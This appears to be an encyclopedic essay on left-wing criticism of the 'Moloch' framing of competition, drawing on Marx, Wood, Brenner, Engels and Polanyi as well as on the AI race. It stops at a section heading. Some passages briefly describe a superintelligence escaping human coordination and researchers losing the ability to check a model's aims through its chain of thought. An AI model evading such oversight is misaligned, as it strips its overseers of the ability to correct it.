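# The criticism that "Moloch" treats capitalist competition as a law of nature

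## What the Moloch framing says about competition

Moloch is a god in the Hebrew Bible to whom worshippers sacrificed their children. In 2014 Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, used the name to personify competition that drives all participants to give up something they value, although none of them wants the result and none can resist the pressure alone. People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) now apply the name to the race between companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On this account, the companies might all prefer to build powerful systems slowly and carefully, but any company that slowed down alone would lose its place to the others.

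Left-wing writers, sociologists and critics of Silicon Valley's futurist ideologies object that explanations of this kind *naturalize* capitalist competition, presenting an arrangement that people made, and could change, as a fact of nature. They also say that such explanations *foreclose* political options, making regulation, public ownership or stronger labour rights seem impossible or keeping them from being considered, without anyone having argued against them. Very few of these critics mention Alexander. Some of the arguments were made before he was born, and later readers have applied them to his essay. How well the arguments fit depends on the essay's content, which is more mixed than its most famous lines suggest.

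### The multipolar trap

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) borrows the god from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* to ask who keeps things the way they are if everybody hates them. Alexander imagines a country with two rules. Every citizen must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks, and if anyone breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it, all the others must unite to kill that person. Each citizen obeys for fear of neighbours who obey for the same reason, so the system can continue without a dictator even if every citizen hates it. Alexander uses the god as a device for making this point. He says that nobody literally believes a demon causes everything, and that treating the system as an agent shows how far it is from being one.

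A long reply on the blog Nintil disputes even this extreme case. Its author is friendlier to markets than Alexander but accepts that bad incentives cause many problems. The reply points out that people have families. Someone would say over dinner that the rules are senseless, the relatives would agree and would not kill each other, and the idea would spread from household to household until the system collapsed. The example works only without the ordinary trust that people bring to any situation.

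Alexander uses the general term "multipolar trap" for a situation in which many competitors each gain by sacrificing a shared value, so that all end up worse off. It unfolds in a fixed order. People compete for some goal, such as profit, and a chance arises to do better by giving up something else, such as clean water or leisure. Those who take the chance prosper, and the rest must follow or drop out. In the end, everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but the thing they gave up is gone. Alexander lists fourteen examples. Capitalism is the fifth, between a population of rats and the competition of two-income families for houses near good schools. Later examples include arms races, cancer, scientific publishing and the United States Congress.

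Alexander's numerical example is a lake full of fish farms, taken from his older, long argument against libertarianism, which is available as Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017). A thousand identical farms, owned by a thousand competing companies, share the lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. But each farm's waste lowers the earnings of every farm on the lake, including its own, by $1 a month. With a thousand farms polluting, each loses $1,000 and nobody makes any money. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month to run. If all the farms install one, the water is clean and each earns $700.

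Then one farmer, Steve, switches his filter off. He saves $300, and his waste costs every farm, including his own, $1. The other farmers notice that he earns $999 while they earn $699. In general, when *k* farms run without a filter, each of them earns 1,000 − *k* dollars, and each farm that still filters earns 700 − *k*.

| Farms without a filter | Each unfiltered farm earns | Each filtered farm earns | The whole lake earns |
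|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 | $700,000 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 | $699,300 |
| 300 | $700 | $400 | $490,000 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 | $420,000 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – | $0 |

A farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he gains $299 whatever the others do. His waste also does $999 of damage to his neighbours, so each switch-off leaves the lake as a whole $700 poorer. Once more than three hundred filters are off, even the farmers not using one earn less than they did when everyone was, but none can earn more by acting alone, because switching a filter back on costs its owner $299. In Alexander's version, Steve comes to his senses when four hundred filters are off and proposes a voluntary Filter Pact. Everyone signs except Mike, who collects $999 a month, and the signatories begin to leave again, since each wants a pact to exist but would prefer to be the only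 farmer outside it.

The story in Slate Star Codex continues for two more paragraphs. Steve can declare himself King of the Lake and force everyone to filter, and the farms then earn more than they would in a free market. Dividing the lake into private plots would not help, since waste drifts across boundaries. Alexander wrote the example as a case for government regulation. When he reprinted it in the essay on Moloch, he ended the quotation at the failed pact and mentioned the remedy only much later, in a separate sentence. A reader who remembers the lake from the essay is likely to remember the problem but not the solution.

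### Where the essay sounds like a law of nature

Alexander's short passage on capitalism describes a manufacturer in a cutthroat industry who runs a garment sweatshop at minimal profit. He might like to pay his workers more, but he would have to raise prices, and cheaper rivals would put him out of business. His rivals may be nice people too, but none of them can raise wages without an "ironclad guarantee" that the others won't undercut them. Alexander says that from a god's-eye view one can design an industry that pays everyone a living wage, but "from within the system, there's no way to enact it." He later extends the point to business in general, saying that Moloch sets its practices and "no one else has any choice in the matter."

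Alexander pairs the garment-maker example with one about rats. A few rats arrive on an island full of food and spend their days relaxing, eating and making art. They breed until there are ten thousand of them and the island can feed no more. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die each generation. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that tried to revive it would go extinct. A sect that limited itself to two offspring per couple would also disappear, overrun by its more numerous neighbours. Alexander argues that companies under sufficiently intense competition lose every value except profit in the same way. He also argues that the market is ruthless for the same reasons as nature, because firms that customers want to buy from survive and inspire imitators, while the others go bankrupt and take their "company DNA" with them.

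Nintil disputes both halves of this argument. The garment-maker's helplessness follows from assuming perfect competition, a limiting case in economics where so many sellers offer the same product that none can influence its price. Real industries are not like that, and real competitors sometimes stop fighting. The reply cites PayPal and X.com, rival payment companies that merged in 2000 when both feared that a market crash would ruin them. Evolution is blind and very slow, whereas people design firms on purpose, copy what works elsewhere and prepare for shortages before they arrive. The reply also raises a possibility that the essay passes over quickly, that many sweatshop owners may not care much about their workers. In that case, the low wages follow from what the owners want, and there is no coordination problem to explain. The essay allows that some capitalists are greedy, but its example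 is an owner who is not, and it gives no way of telling how common such owners are.

The river metaphor best fits the charge of naturalizing. Alexander says that one can predict the shape of a civilization's institutions by assuming that people will obey incentives, just as one can predict a river's course by assuming that water will obey gravity. In his account, institutions were no more designed to be just or prosperous than rivers were to be beautiful or navigable, and both result from "randomly determined initial conditions." He describes looking down on Las Vegas from a tall building and concluding that Caesar's Palace, a casino built as a replica of ancient Rome, existed as a possibility in the terrain before any entrepreneur built it. But the terrain he describes includes "regulatory regimes" as well as neurobiology and economics, and legislators write regulatory regimes. The metaphor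 puts their work in the same category as the slope of a hillside, and Alexander calls the starting conditions random where a historian would want to know who arranged them.

### Where it says the opposite

Right after the river image, Alexander writes that people can change incentives to get better institutions, just as they can level terrain and dig channels. He suggests three modest utopias that hardly anyone would oppose: a government that stops paying large subsidies to corporations, a world in which every army is half its present size, and hospitals with compatible record systems. He later says that government can "easily" solve the pollution of the lake, and that the answer to companies that pollute or harm their workers is regulation. So the line about there being no way to pay a living wage "from within the system" means that no single manufacturer can do so alone under the existing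 rules, not that nobody can bring it about.

He insists that bad business practices do not require greedy businessmen. He says he knows little about Marx, but he credits Marx with understanding this very well and says that people who reduce him to "capitalists are greedy" do him a disservice.

In the essay, people escape through coordination, which covers any arrangement (law, contract, custom, bargaining) by which competitors bind themselves to a better joint outcome. Coordination needs an agreement and some means of enforcing it. A state has laws and police. Students who shun cheats also have a rule and a punishment, and Alexander says the same of guilds, religions, schools, friendships and criminal gangs. His list omits trade unions, which is odd because the garment-maker's trouble would end if every rival had to pay the same wage. Nintil mentions unions, as a type of cartel, in a defence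 of cartels.

The essay qualifies each of these hopeful passages. People can dig canals only when they have an incentive to, "which is not always." Governments can rescue companies from traps, but politicians compete for office and fall into traps of their own. They keep subsidies flowing because they fear losing donors, and they keep prison sentences long because one released prisoner who reoffends could end a career. If people always follow incentives, so do those who try to change the incentives, which makes it hard to explain how reform ever starts. The essay does not resolve this, but it notes that things go uphill "surprisingly often" and asks what has been holding the traps back.

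### Four restraints and a gardener

Alexander finds four restraints on competition. The first is excess resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to reach it have plenty to eat until others arrive, and he thinks humanity is now in a similar interval, with enough to spare for art and philosophy. The second is physical limitation. A slave-owner who never fed his slaves or let them sleep would soon get less work out of them, so cruelty stops being profitable at some point short of the worst imaginable. He calls the third utility maximization, meaning that many competitions reward satisfying human wants. Even under heavy pressure, a coffee plantation in Ethiopia must grow coffee that Americans will drink and offer terms that Ethiopians will accept. The fourth is coordination, the only one he calls a good reason.

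The coffee plantation example shows how easily the third restraint can fail. Suppose a new pesticide raises yields but makes customers ill, and neither they nor the regulators know yet. After a baby boom, there might be five workers for every job, which would let the owner cut wages to the minimum workers can physically survive on. If a machine can pick coffee more cheaply than people, the owner no longer needs to please workers at all. The restraint never protected some interests, such as those of a rare bird whose habitat the plantation occupies, unless losing the bird would put off customers or workers.

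He thinks technology wears away all the restraints. Drugs and tracking devices loosen the physical limits on exploitation. Minds that can copy themselves would use up any surplus as fast as it appeared. Once robots do everything more cheaply, most people have nothing to offer an employer and no money to spend as customers, so the market stops serving them. The internet could improve coordination by helping people organize, but coordination works only while those who coordinate hold more than half of the available force. A machine much more powerful than humanity would take that majority away.

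Alexander's proposed way out is a gardener, his image for a single power that stands above all competition and can end it. An ordinary government is a limited gardener. He briefly considers monarchy, reasoning that a king has already won and so answers to no incentive, but backs away because one man's whims may be as destructive as any trap. He sees only an unpleasant trade-off between tyranny and the failure to coordinate. (A king also depends on generals and officials who could replace him, so he probably does not stand outside competition.) A single country that walled itself off would not be safe either. If it subordinated capitalism to human interests and banned research on strong AI, foreigners who did neither would outcompete it, unless it joined their race or spent more and more of its wealth on the wall.

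The remaining option is a gardener for the whole universe, which Alexander thinks people could build as a superintelligence. This machine would far exceed human abilities and improve itself so fast that no rival could catch up. It could protect human values permanently if it shared them, but otherwise it would be the final trap. Alexander thus treats regulation as effective but temporary, and places his long-run hope in a superintelligence.

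### How the word entered the AI debate

Researchers on AI risk noticed the essay early. In a forum reply titled *Moloch*, a writer at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied threats to humanity's survival, recommended the essay and said the institute might research the idea. The word reached a wider public in 2023, when the race to build chatbots became an obvious example of it. That year Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, used it to describe the pressure on the companies building chatbots. So did Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player who now makes videos and podcasts about game theory.

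Boeree gave a full account of what she means by Moloch in Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), an interview with the podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg. She describes Moloch as the god of unhealthy competition. One of her examples is the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match people across most kinds of mental work. Google DeepMind was alone at first, then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta joined, and each newcomer gave all of them more reason to put resources into progress and fewer into safety. She also applies the word to climate change, deforestation, clickbait and the photo filters that make people dislike their own faces, and calls Moloch arguably *the* source of the world's biggest problems. But she thinks competition can be healthy when what benefits the individual also benefits the whole,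 as in the Olympic Games and the search for the Higgs boson by rival teams at CERN. She also thinks unhealthy competition can be overcome. For example, she says that heavy penalties, better information and a governing body make cheating at the Games less likely.

The word has since become established. Boeree and Tegmark both appear in The Last Invention's *The Scouts*, a podcast episode about how an earlier decade's hopes collided with an AI arms race. On 29 September 2026, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute released *Visualizing Moloch*, a podcast episode about a short film on the AI race. Similar ideas appear under other names. Kristian Rönn discussed the AI arms race in Clearer Thinking's *Darwinian Demons* (2025). In a public talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values can compete with "locust-like" ones after AGI arrives, and he analysed several versions of the worry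 (*Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, 2025).

Economists can describe the same race without invoking Moloch. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports on a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each devotes a larger share to speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely. Firms may even go on racing when the expected value of reaching AGI has turned negative, because a disaster would hit them whether or not they took part. The race resembles the fish-farm lake with higher stakes, but the modellers treat the structure of the market as something a government can choose. They ask how many firms there should be and which policies would shift the incentives. They also find that one firm's credible commitment to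 go more slowly should lead its rivals to slow down too, which the farmers' payoffs rule out.

### Two charges

Critics of the Moloch framing tend to combine two accusations, that it misdescribes competition and that it discourages political action. Different evidence bears on each, and either could be true without the other.

The charge of misdescription is a claim about markets that can be tested against history and economics. It has two versions. Nintil argues that the pressure on firms is weaker than Alexander thinks, since owners have room to choose and often cooperate. Marxists mostly accept that the pressure is real and severe, but object that the essay ignores its source. It begins with a garment-maker already in a cutthroat industry and does not examine the laws and distribution of property that put him and his workers there. A critic who uses both versions needs to explain how they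 fit together, because only the first implies that the garment-maker is freer than the essay allows.

The charge that the Moloch framing discourages people is about its effect on audiences, which is separate from its accuracy, since even an accurate account of a trap might leave people resigned to it. Boeree defended the word by telling Clearer Thinking that it helps to have "a bad guy with a name and a face." Greenberg agreed, saying that people find it hard to care about an abstract problem that seems to arise naturally, and that an enemy can rally them. On their view, the god's name counters the sense that nothing can be done. Whether they are right depends on what listeners do after hearing it, which can't be determined from the essay's text. But the essay's ranking of remedies does support the critics. It presents regulation as something that works for a while and within borders, and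 the superintelligent gardener as the only lasting way out, so a reader who accepts the whole argument has some reason to work on building the right machine before working to pass the right law.

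## The argument that Moloch is another name for capitalism

Alexander knew that many readers of *Howl* take Moloch to mean capitalism. Near the start of his essay, he writes that capitalism is a big piece of what Moloch means but "doesn't quite fit." He tries the word in lines of the poem where it sounds absurd, asking for instance whether capitalism is a thing "whose fate is a cloud of sexless hydrogen." He gives a better reason later, when he lists traps that include rats, cancer and arms races. If capitalism is one of many such traps, a writer who uses a name for all of them isn't hiding anything. Marxists would reply that competition between firms has its own history and causes, and that grouping it with rats and tumours obscures both.

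### Moloch before Alexander

Writers used the name Moloch to criticize money and machines long before Ginsberg did. The Marxist historian Jairus Banaji traces the name in Historical Materialism's *Allen Ginsberg*, from Karl Marx's economic manuscripts of late 1862 through a silent film to Ginsberg's poem.

In *Theories of Surplus Value*, Marx compares a manufacturer with someone who lends money at interest. The manufacturer buys materials, hires workers, and sells the product for more than he spent. Marx abbreviates this as M–C–M′ (money, commodities, more money), and the work in the middle is easy to see. The lender hands over money and later receives more of it, M–M′. Marx thinks the interest comes out of the borrower's profit, and that profit comes from workers' unpaid labour, but the lender need never meet a worker. To the lender, money seems to yield interest as a pear tree yields pears.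 Marx calls interest-bearing capital the perfect fetish, a thing to which people attribute powers that come from their relations with one another.

Compound interest is the extreme case. If a lender leaves £100 to accumulate at 5 per cent a year, the claim grows to about £13,150 after a century and about £1.7 million after two, regardless of what happens in the workshops that are supposed to pay it. Marx says capital in this form looks like "a Moloch demanding the whole world as a sacrifice," which it claims as its due but never fully receives. He means that it looks this way to people who have lost sight of the labour behind it. In the same passage he mocks reformers who attack interest but leave capitalist production alone. He would probably have objected in a similar way to critics who attack Moloch but leave out property and wages, though this extends his argument to an essay written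 a century and a half later.

The biblical Moloch may have been a practice that later readers mistook for a being, much as Marx thought people mistake capital for one. Moment's *Beware the Fires of Moloch* (2023), a short history of the word, cites Daniel Vainstub, an archaeologist at Ben-Gurion University. He thinks the Bible's grammar misleads readers and that Moloch was never a god but a kind of sacrifice, which people most often made to the Canaanite god Baal.

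In Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), the hero sees the great machine of an automated factory turn into Moloch. Ginsberg's notes say that he took the word from this film, although the image came to him in drug-induced visions of the upper storeys of a San Francisco hotel. In the second part of *Howl*, which he wrote in 1955, Moloch has a soul of "electricity and banks," but Ginsberg also gives the name to prisons, armies, judges and Congress. Banaji concludes that the poem's Moloch is capitalism in a total sense, including the military state. Under that definition, Alexander's line about hydrogen is no longer a counterexample, because readers usually take it to mean the hydrogen bomb, which the American state built. But the definition also covers courts, prisons and armies, which are all far older than capitalism. If "capitalism" includes all of these, "Moloch is capitalism" is true by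 definition and explains very little.

### Folklore in place of political economy

The sociologist Mark Carrigan is one of the few critics who challenge the word "Moloch" itself. His 2023 blog post, *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse...*, responds to Max Tegmark's interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. To explain why companies race towards a goal that he thinks may destroy everyone, Tegmark said that Moloch is tricking people into it, and that even those who see the trick "still have no choice but to fall for it."

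Carrigan points out that Tegmark was describing competition between capitalist firms but drew on folklore rather than political economy or even ordinary neoclassical economics. Carrigan says that Tegmark sometimes uses "Moloch" in the interview as just a synonym for capitalist competition. At other points Tegmark attributes people's destructive motives to Moloch's influence, and Carrigan is "pretty certain" that Tegmark means a real force in the social world, not an allegory.

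The accusation of literal belief looks weak. Alexander disclaims it, and *Moloch an illustrated primer*, a guide for newcomers, presents the name as shorthand for the feeling that a system is so bad that somebody must have designed it to fail. Carrigan's post is only a few paragraphs about one interview, and he ends by asking whether readers have seen other examples. Tegmark's sentence makes sense if "Moloch" stands for competitive pressure. But this defense concedes Carrigan's other point. Once the sentence is about companies, a listener can ask who finances them and which laws they operate under, and a god's name does not prompt those questions.

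Some people who use the word do draw a practical lesson from it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom told Moment that people who recognize the pattern might "design systems less likely to produce these Molochian outcomes." However, he was speaking of systems in general and did not mention capitalism.

Other writers on the left name capitalism directly. In *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism*, published in Jacobin in November 2026, the media sociologist Nick Couldry starts from a blog post by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki feared that AI models would soon take over their own improvement, and that researchers were losing the ability to check a model's aims by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. Yet he proposed pacing the work rather than halting it, because self-improvement "is the only way to remain at the AI frontier."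 Couldry treats this reasoning as a symptom. "The disease is capitalism," he writes, though he then narrows the claim to say that a deep conflict with human life is inevitable when people develop very powerful computation almost exclusively for corporate profit, national economic competition and abstract efficiency.

Couldry's diagnosis does not mention Moloch, so it bears on the Moloch framing only by comparison, but the two explanations are similar. Pachocki sees a danger and stays in the race because leaving it means falling behind, which is the same mechanism Tegmark attributes to Moloch. Couldry calls the result inevitable, but only while profit and economic rivalry govern the work. He also reports that OpenAI pulled its GPT-6.1 Astra model about three weeks after Pachocki's post, and he doubts that companies will show the same restraint when more money is at stake. If he is right, the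 pressure varies with the sums involved, which is a weaker claim than inevitability. National competition, which is also on his list, fits his diagnosis awkwardly because a publicly owned laboratory could face just as much of it.

*The silent bomb*, an article in the socialist journal *Links*, comes closer still to Alexander. Its author accepts that AI companies cannot stop on their own, because whoever slows down loses to the others, and places the core of the problem in "the structure of ownership and competition." Sanders and Schneier (2026) make a milder version of the argument in *Separating AI's Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*. They want people to discuss the technology separately from the political and economic system around it, and they call for structural reform of that system.

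### Compulsion without villains

Marx argued in *Capital* (1867) that capitalists are not free to be kind, because free competition acts on each of them as an external coercive law. In the preface, he declined to hold individuals responsible for the social relations that had formed them. Alexander's garment-maker, who would like to pay more but can't, faces the kind of constraint Marx described.

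The pressure works through prices. Suppose a coat costs £10 to make and sells for £11. One manufacturer finds a way to make it for £8 and charges £10. He earns £2 a coat, while rivals who match his price earn nothing. They copy his method, the price falls to £9, and they all earn £1 a coat again. A manufacturer who kept the old method would now lose £1 on every coat.

Alexander's traps follow the same sequence, but here the customers get cheaper coats. Whether anything valuable was sacrificed depends on how the first manufacturer saved his £2. He may have bought a better sewing machine, or he may have kept children at work until midnight, a kind of practice that pottery owners asked Parliament to restrict in 1863 because none of them could afford to give it up alone. Capitalist competition produces both improvements and sacrifices, but "Moloch" refers only to the sacrifices, which is a reason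 to resist equating it with capitalism, whichever side does so.

Some left-wing critics reject this picture of helpless owners. Blakeley (2026), in *We didn't choose AI. Capital did*, argues that capital is concentrated in a few massive companies rather than spread across many small businesses in perfect competition. Those companies planned the AI boom, spending $1 trillion that could have gone to housing or medicines. On her view, saying they were compelled would excuse people who made a choice. This is hard to reconcile with the view in Links that no company can stop. The two views can be partly reconciled, since a few giants can plan on an enormous scale and still fear one another. The trap then describes how the giants deal with each other, and Blakeley's complaint is that nobody else had a say over the trillion dollars.

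### English tenants and the market in leases

People have traded for thousands of years, mostly without the pressure that Marx described, so the origin of that pressure needs explaining. The historians Ellen Meiksins Wood and Robert Brenner gave the best-known Marxist answer. Neither was writing about Alexander, whose essay came decades after Brenner first published the argument in 1976.

In her 1994 essay *From Opportunity to Imperative*, Wood observes that dictionaries define a market as an opportunity, a place where people can buy and sell if they wish. Yet people also speak of market *forces*, which implies coercion. She asks when the opportunity became compulsory. The answer depends on market compulsion, the pressure on firms and workers to match their rivals because they must sell in a market to survive.

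According to Wood's *The Agrarian Origins of Capitalism*, for most of history the people who worked the land also possessed it. Lords and states used force or legal privilege to take part of what these peasants produced. Peasants sold surpluses at market, and merchants grew rich by buying goods in one place and selling them for more in another, but neither had to produce more cheaply than a competitor to keep living as they did.

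England began to diverge in the sixteenth century. Its lords had given up much of their private military and judicial power to a centralized state, so they were less able than French lords to take wealth from peasants by force. But they owned an unusually large share of the land, and tenants worked most of it. A growing number of those tenants paid rents set by the market instead of custom, so prospective tenants had to bid against each other for leases.

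For example, suppose a farm yields crops worth £40 a year, the tenant's family needs £25 to live, and the customary rent is £15. A neighbour who has learned to rotate crops thinks he can get £50 from the same fields, so he offers the landlord £22 in rent. If the sitting tenant matches the offer at his old output, he keeps £18, which will not feed his family. He must raise his output to at least £47 or lose the farm. Once every tenant can produce £50, the bidding pushes rents towards £25. The landlord then collects the extra £10, and each family is left with the £25 it had at the start.

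A peasant with secure possession of the same farm could have ignored the neighbour. He might be poorer, and royal officials might tax him heavily, but he would not lose his fields for farming them in the old way. Wood adds that ownership no longer gave much protection once competition was established, because small owners who sold in the same markets as the most productive farmers could also fail.

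The tenant is in the same position as Alexander's garment-maker, and Wood explains how he got there. Villages had long limited what anyone could do with land, protecting common grazing and the right to gather firewood or glean after the harvest. Improving landlords fought these customs in court, and judges often accepted increased productivity as a reason to override them. The monarchy resisted enclosure, which extinguished common rights, to some degree until the landed classes gained control of the state. In the eighteenth century Parliament itself passed acts of enclosure. In Wood's account of England, the restraints came first and powerful people used the law to remove them, whereas Alexander's lake example starts with competition, which a government may later restrain.

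In a multipolar trap, every competitor has a reason to want a way out. Landlords and the more successful tenants in English agriculture had no such reason, because they gained from the competition. If English agriculture were simply a failure of coordination, a better agreement should have pleased everybody, but the winners fought it.

Wood directs her sharpest criticism at histories that explain capitalism by the removal of obstacles. In these accounts, people are naturally inclined to trade, towns give them room to do it, and capitalism grows once bad government and religion stop interfering. She objects that historians who argue this way assume what they should explain, because they place capitalism in human nature from the start and look only for what held it back. Brenner made a related case against historians who explained economic change by population growth and decline. After the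 Black Death, labour was scarce across Europe, but serfdom faded in the west and tightened in the east. He concluded that similar population changes had different results depending on who controlled the land.

### What other historians object to

Some historians deny that English farming was special, because total French output in the eighteenth century was about equal to England's. Wood answers that France needed far more people to produce the same amount. About 85 to 90 per cent of the French still lived in the countryside in 1789. By 1850, 40.8 per cent of the population of England and Wales lived in towns, against 14.4 per cent in France. These figures support her claim about output per worker, but they can't establish on their own that competition for leases caused the difference.

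Another objection is that Marxists usually define capitalism by wage labour, and only a minority of people in seventeenth-century England lived entirely on wages. Wood does not insist on calling that economy capitalist. She argues that tenants who hired nobody already had to compete, and that this competition later ruined many of them, which created the class of wage workers.

Wood and Brenner trace capitalism to the countryside, but Brenner's own later book on London's overseas traders poses a problem for this argument because it gives a new group of merchants a large part in the English Revolution. Wood (1996), in *Capitalism, Merchants and Bourgeois Revolution*, addresses this problem and the historian Perry Anderson's review of Brenner's book. The two positions are compatible if merchants helped to win a political struggle without creating the economic compulsion, and Wood maintains elsewhere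 that merchants prospered under feudalism.

Christopher McAuley objected that both historians leave too small a role for empire and for peoples outside Europe, which narrows their vision of how capitalism might end. Wood, in *A Response to Critics*, calls the inference a non sequitur, since people who played no part in creating capitalism could still help end it. This answers the inference about the future but does not settle the more serious historical question of how much colonial wealth contributed to England's development.

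The outcome of these disputes has limited bearing on the charge of naturalizing. People created market compulsion, whether landlords, merchants or colonizers did the most to create it. Only the view that capitalism is human nature set free would support calling it natural. But an arrangement that had a beginning may still be hard to end. Farming also began at particular times and places, and Alexander lists it among his traps because peoples who farmed displaced those who did not. Wood writes that capitalism has a beginning "and (no doubt) an end," but her history supports only the claim that it had a beginning.

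### Engels on the struggle for existence

Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, described one way competition can come to look natural. In a letter of November 1875, *Engels to Pyotr Lavrov*, he told the Russian socialist how he would attack the "bourgeois Darwinists," writers who explained human history as a struggle for existence. He said they had performed a conjurer's trick. They had carried Thomas Hobbes's war of all against all, the economists' doctrine of competition and Thomas Malthus's theory of population from society into nature, then carried the same ideas back into history and claimed to have proved them eternal laws of human society.

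He accepted evolution, though he thought natural selection was a provisional account of it. He complained that the same writers had earlier seen only cooperation in nature, such as plants supplying animals with oxygen and animals supplying plants with manure. He wrote that nature contains both struggle and cooperation, and that either picture alone is one-sided. He also thought that the first humans lived in bands and that their social instinct was essential to their evolution.

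Engels's main argument against applying the struggle for existence in nature back to human society is that animals at most collect, while humans produce. An animal species that has eaten its food supply must starve or move. Humans can grow more, and Engels thought capitalism regularly produced more than it could sell while keeping the producers from what they needed. Hunger in such a society comes from how people distribute goods, so a law about scarce food does not explain it.

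The letter's point about borrowing is weaker than it may seem. Darwin acknowledged a debt to Malthus, but an idea that comes from economics can still be true of finches, and biologists have since found ample evidence for natural selection that doesn't depend on economics. Engels's point about proof is stronger, because evidence that selection occurs among finches doesn't show that any human institution is permanent.

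### Rats, firms and selection

Alexander's comparison of firms with his island rats comes close to what Engels was mocking, since it uses nature to explain the market. In 1786, the English clergyman Joseph Townsend had used another island of competing animals to argue against poor relief.

But Alexander's comparison of capitalism to evolution depends only on a shared mechanism of selection. He does not infer that capitalism is eternal because evolution is. Selection requires that competitors differ in some trait, that the trait affect which of them survive or grow, and that later competitors inherit or copy it. Firms can meet these conditions even under recently passed laws. Alexander also limits his claim to "sufficiently intense" competition and admits that real evolution is less severe than his island example.

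So the comparison survives Engels's objection, but Wood's distinction between opportunity and compulsion reveals a different weakness. Suppose that ruthless firms grow by 5 per cent a year and decent ones by 3 per cent, and that ruthless firms start with a tenth of the market. The ruthless firms will need about 228 years to reach nine-tenths of it, and the decent firms will have grown every year in the meantime. Selection has operated throughout without forcing anyone to do anything. For the rats, any disadvantage is eventually fatal because the island can feed only a fixed number. For a firm, a disadvantage becomes fatal when it can no longer pay its rent, its debts or its suppliers. Property law, credit and the size of the market, which have no equivalent for the rats, determine when that happens.

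The comparison therefore does not require capitalism to be natural, but readers can easily miss the important question of who made losing fatal, because nobody asks that about the island. Wood can name the landlords, judges and members of Parliament who helped to make it fatal in England.

Her own account, however, relies on the sort of trap Alexander describes. She argues, while admitting the point is contentious, that competitive pressure from England forced other countries to develop along capitalist lines. Those countries could neither ignore England nor restrain it alone. Such pressure can also affect states without capitalist markets, as the Soviet Union's part in the arms race suggests. Capitalism may have begun in one place and still have spread in a way that fits the Moloch framing well.

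Wood is also more pessimistic than Alexander about partial remedies. Alexander thinks regulation can rescue the garment-maker if it binds his rivals too. Wood holds that there is "no escape from exploitation" wherever market imperatives govern how people live, even in worker-owned firms. Their workers would still have to match competitors' costs, if necessary by pushing themselves harder. By her reasoning, a law that raised wages across the garment industry would help its workers, but their employers would keep looking for other costs to cut.

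## Polanyi's argument that markets are made by states

Wood traced market compulsion to the farm leases of sixteenth-century England. In *The Great Transformation*, the economic historian Karl Polanyi (1944) put the decisive step much later, in 1834, when Parliament rewrote the law on poor relief. He argued that governments had deliberately built the competitive economy of the nineteenth century, and that economists had then described it as natural. Polanyi died fifty years before Alexander wrote about Moloch, so using his argument against the essay means extending it.

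### Economies inside societies

Polanyi begins by arguing from anthropology that in most societies people produce and share goods through kinship, religion and politics, and private gain plays a small part. This is the idea of embeddedness, that economic life normally operates within social, legal and political rules. In the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, a man gave the best of his harvest to his sister's household. He wasn't paid, but he gained a reputation as a good gardener and relative, and his wife's kin provided for his own household in the same way. The chief stored a large part of the island's produce and gave it out at feasts. Islanders also made long voyages to exchange shell armbands and necklaces with fixed partners, without haggling, and a single piece could take ten years to travel round the ring of islands.

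Markets existed alongside such arrangements, but most involved little competition. Long-distance trade brought in what a region lacked, as when England traded woollens for Portuguese wine. Local trade dealt in goods too heavy or perishable to carry far. Sellers of similar goods regularly competed only in national markets, which governments regulated closely. England's Statute of Artificers, which controlled wages and apprenticeships, was in force from 1563 until 1813–14. If Polanyi is right, competition became a general rule of economic life very late, and Alexander's garment-maker lives in an unusual period.

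Polanyi's thesis now often circulates in a stronger form. In Tax Research UK's *Economic questions the Karl Polanyi question* (2025), it becomes the slogan that markets are "made, not found", created by law and enforced by states. But Polanyi wrote that markets developed naturally out of long-distance trade, at fords and seaports where carriers had to stop. He thought governments had to create a market *economy*, in which prices alone determine what people produce and what income they have. The existence of ancient markets, such as a fish market at a port, doesn't contradict that claim.

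### Labour, land and money

An economy of this kind needs a market in everything that production uses, including labour, land and money. Polanyi defines a commodity as an object that people produce for sale, and none of these three fits. Labour is what living people do, land is nature, and money is a token that banks or governments issue. He therefore calls them fictitious commodities. People buy and sell them at real prices, but the law and the economy have to treat them as if they had been produced for sale.

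The fiction matters most when a price falls. A merchant can store unsold coats until prices recover, but a weaver can't store this week's labour, and he has to eat in the meantime. If the work moves to another town, he must move too, away from the neighbours who might have helped him. Polanyi thought that a society that left people and land entirely to such markets would destroy both. Businesses were also at risk, because when gold limited the supply of money, prices could fall although costs had not, and sound firms went bankrupt. He saw central banking as a way to protect capitalists from the market system itself.

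Polanyi's explanation of why anyone took this risk starts with machines. A merchant who handed out wool to cottage spinners lost little when trade stopped, because the spinners bore most of the loss. A factory owner with expensive, specialized machinery had to keep it running for years to recover the investment, so he needed to be able to buy labour and materials at any time. Polanyi calls the spread of markets to labour, land and money the "inevitable consequence" of bringing factories into a commercial society, which complicates the use of his book as an argument against inevitability. In his account, Parliament made the labour market, but under pressure that he did not think it could have resisted for long.

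### The reform of 1834

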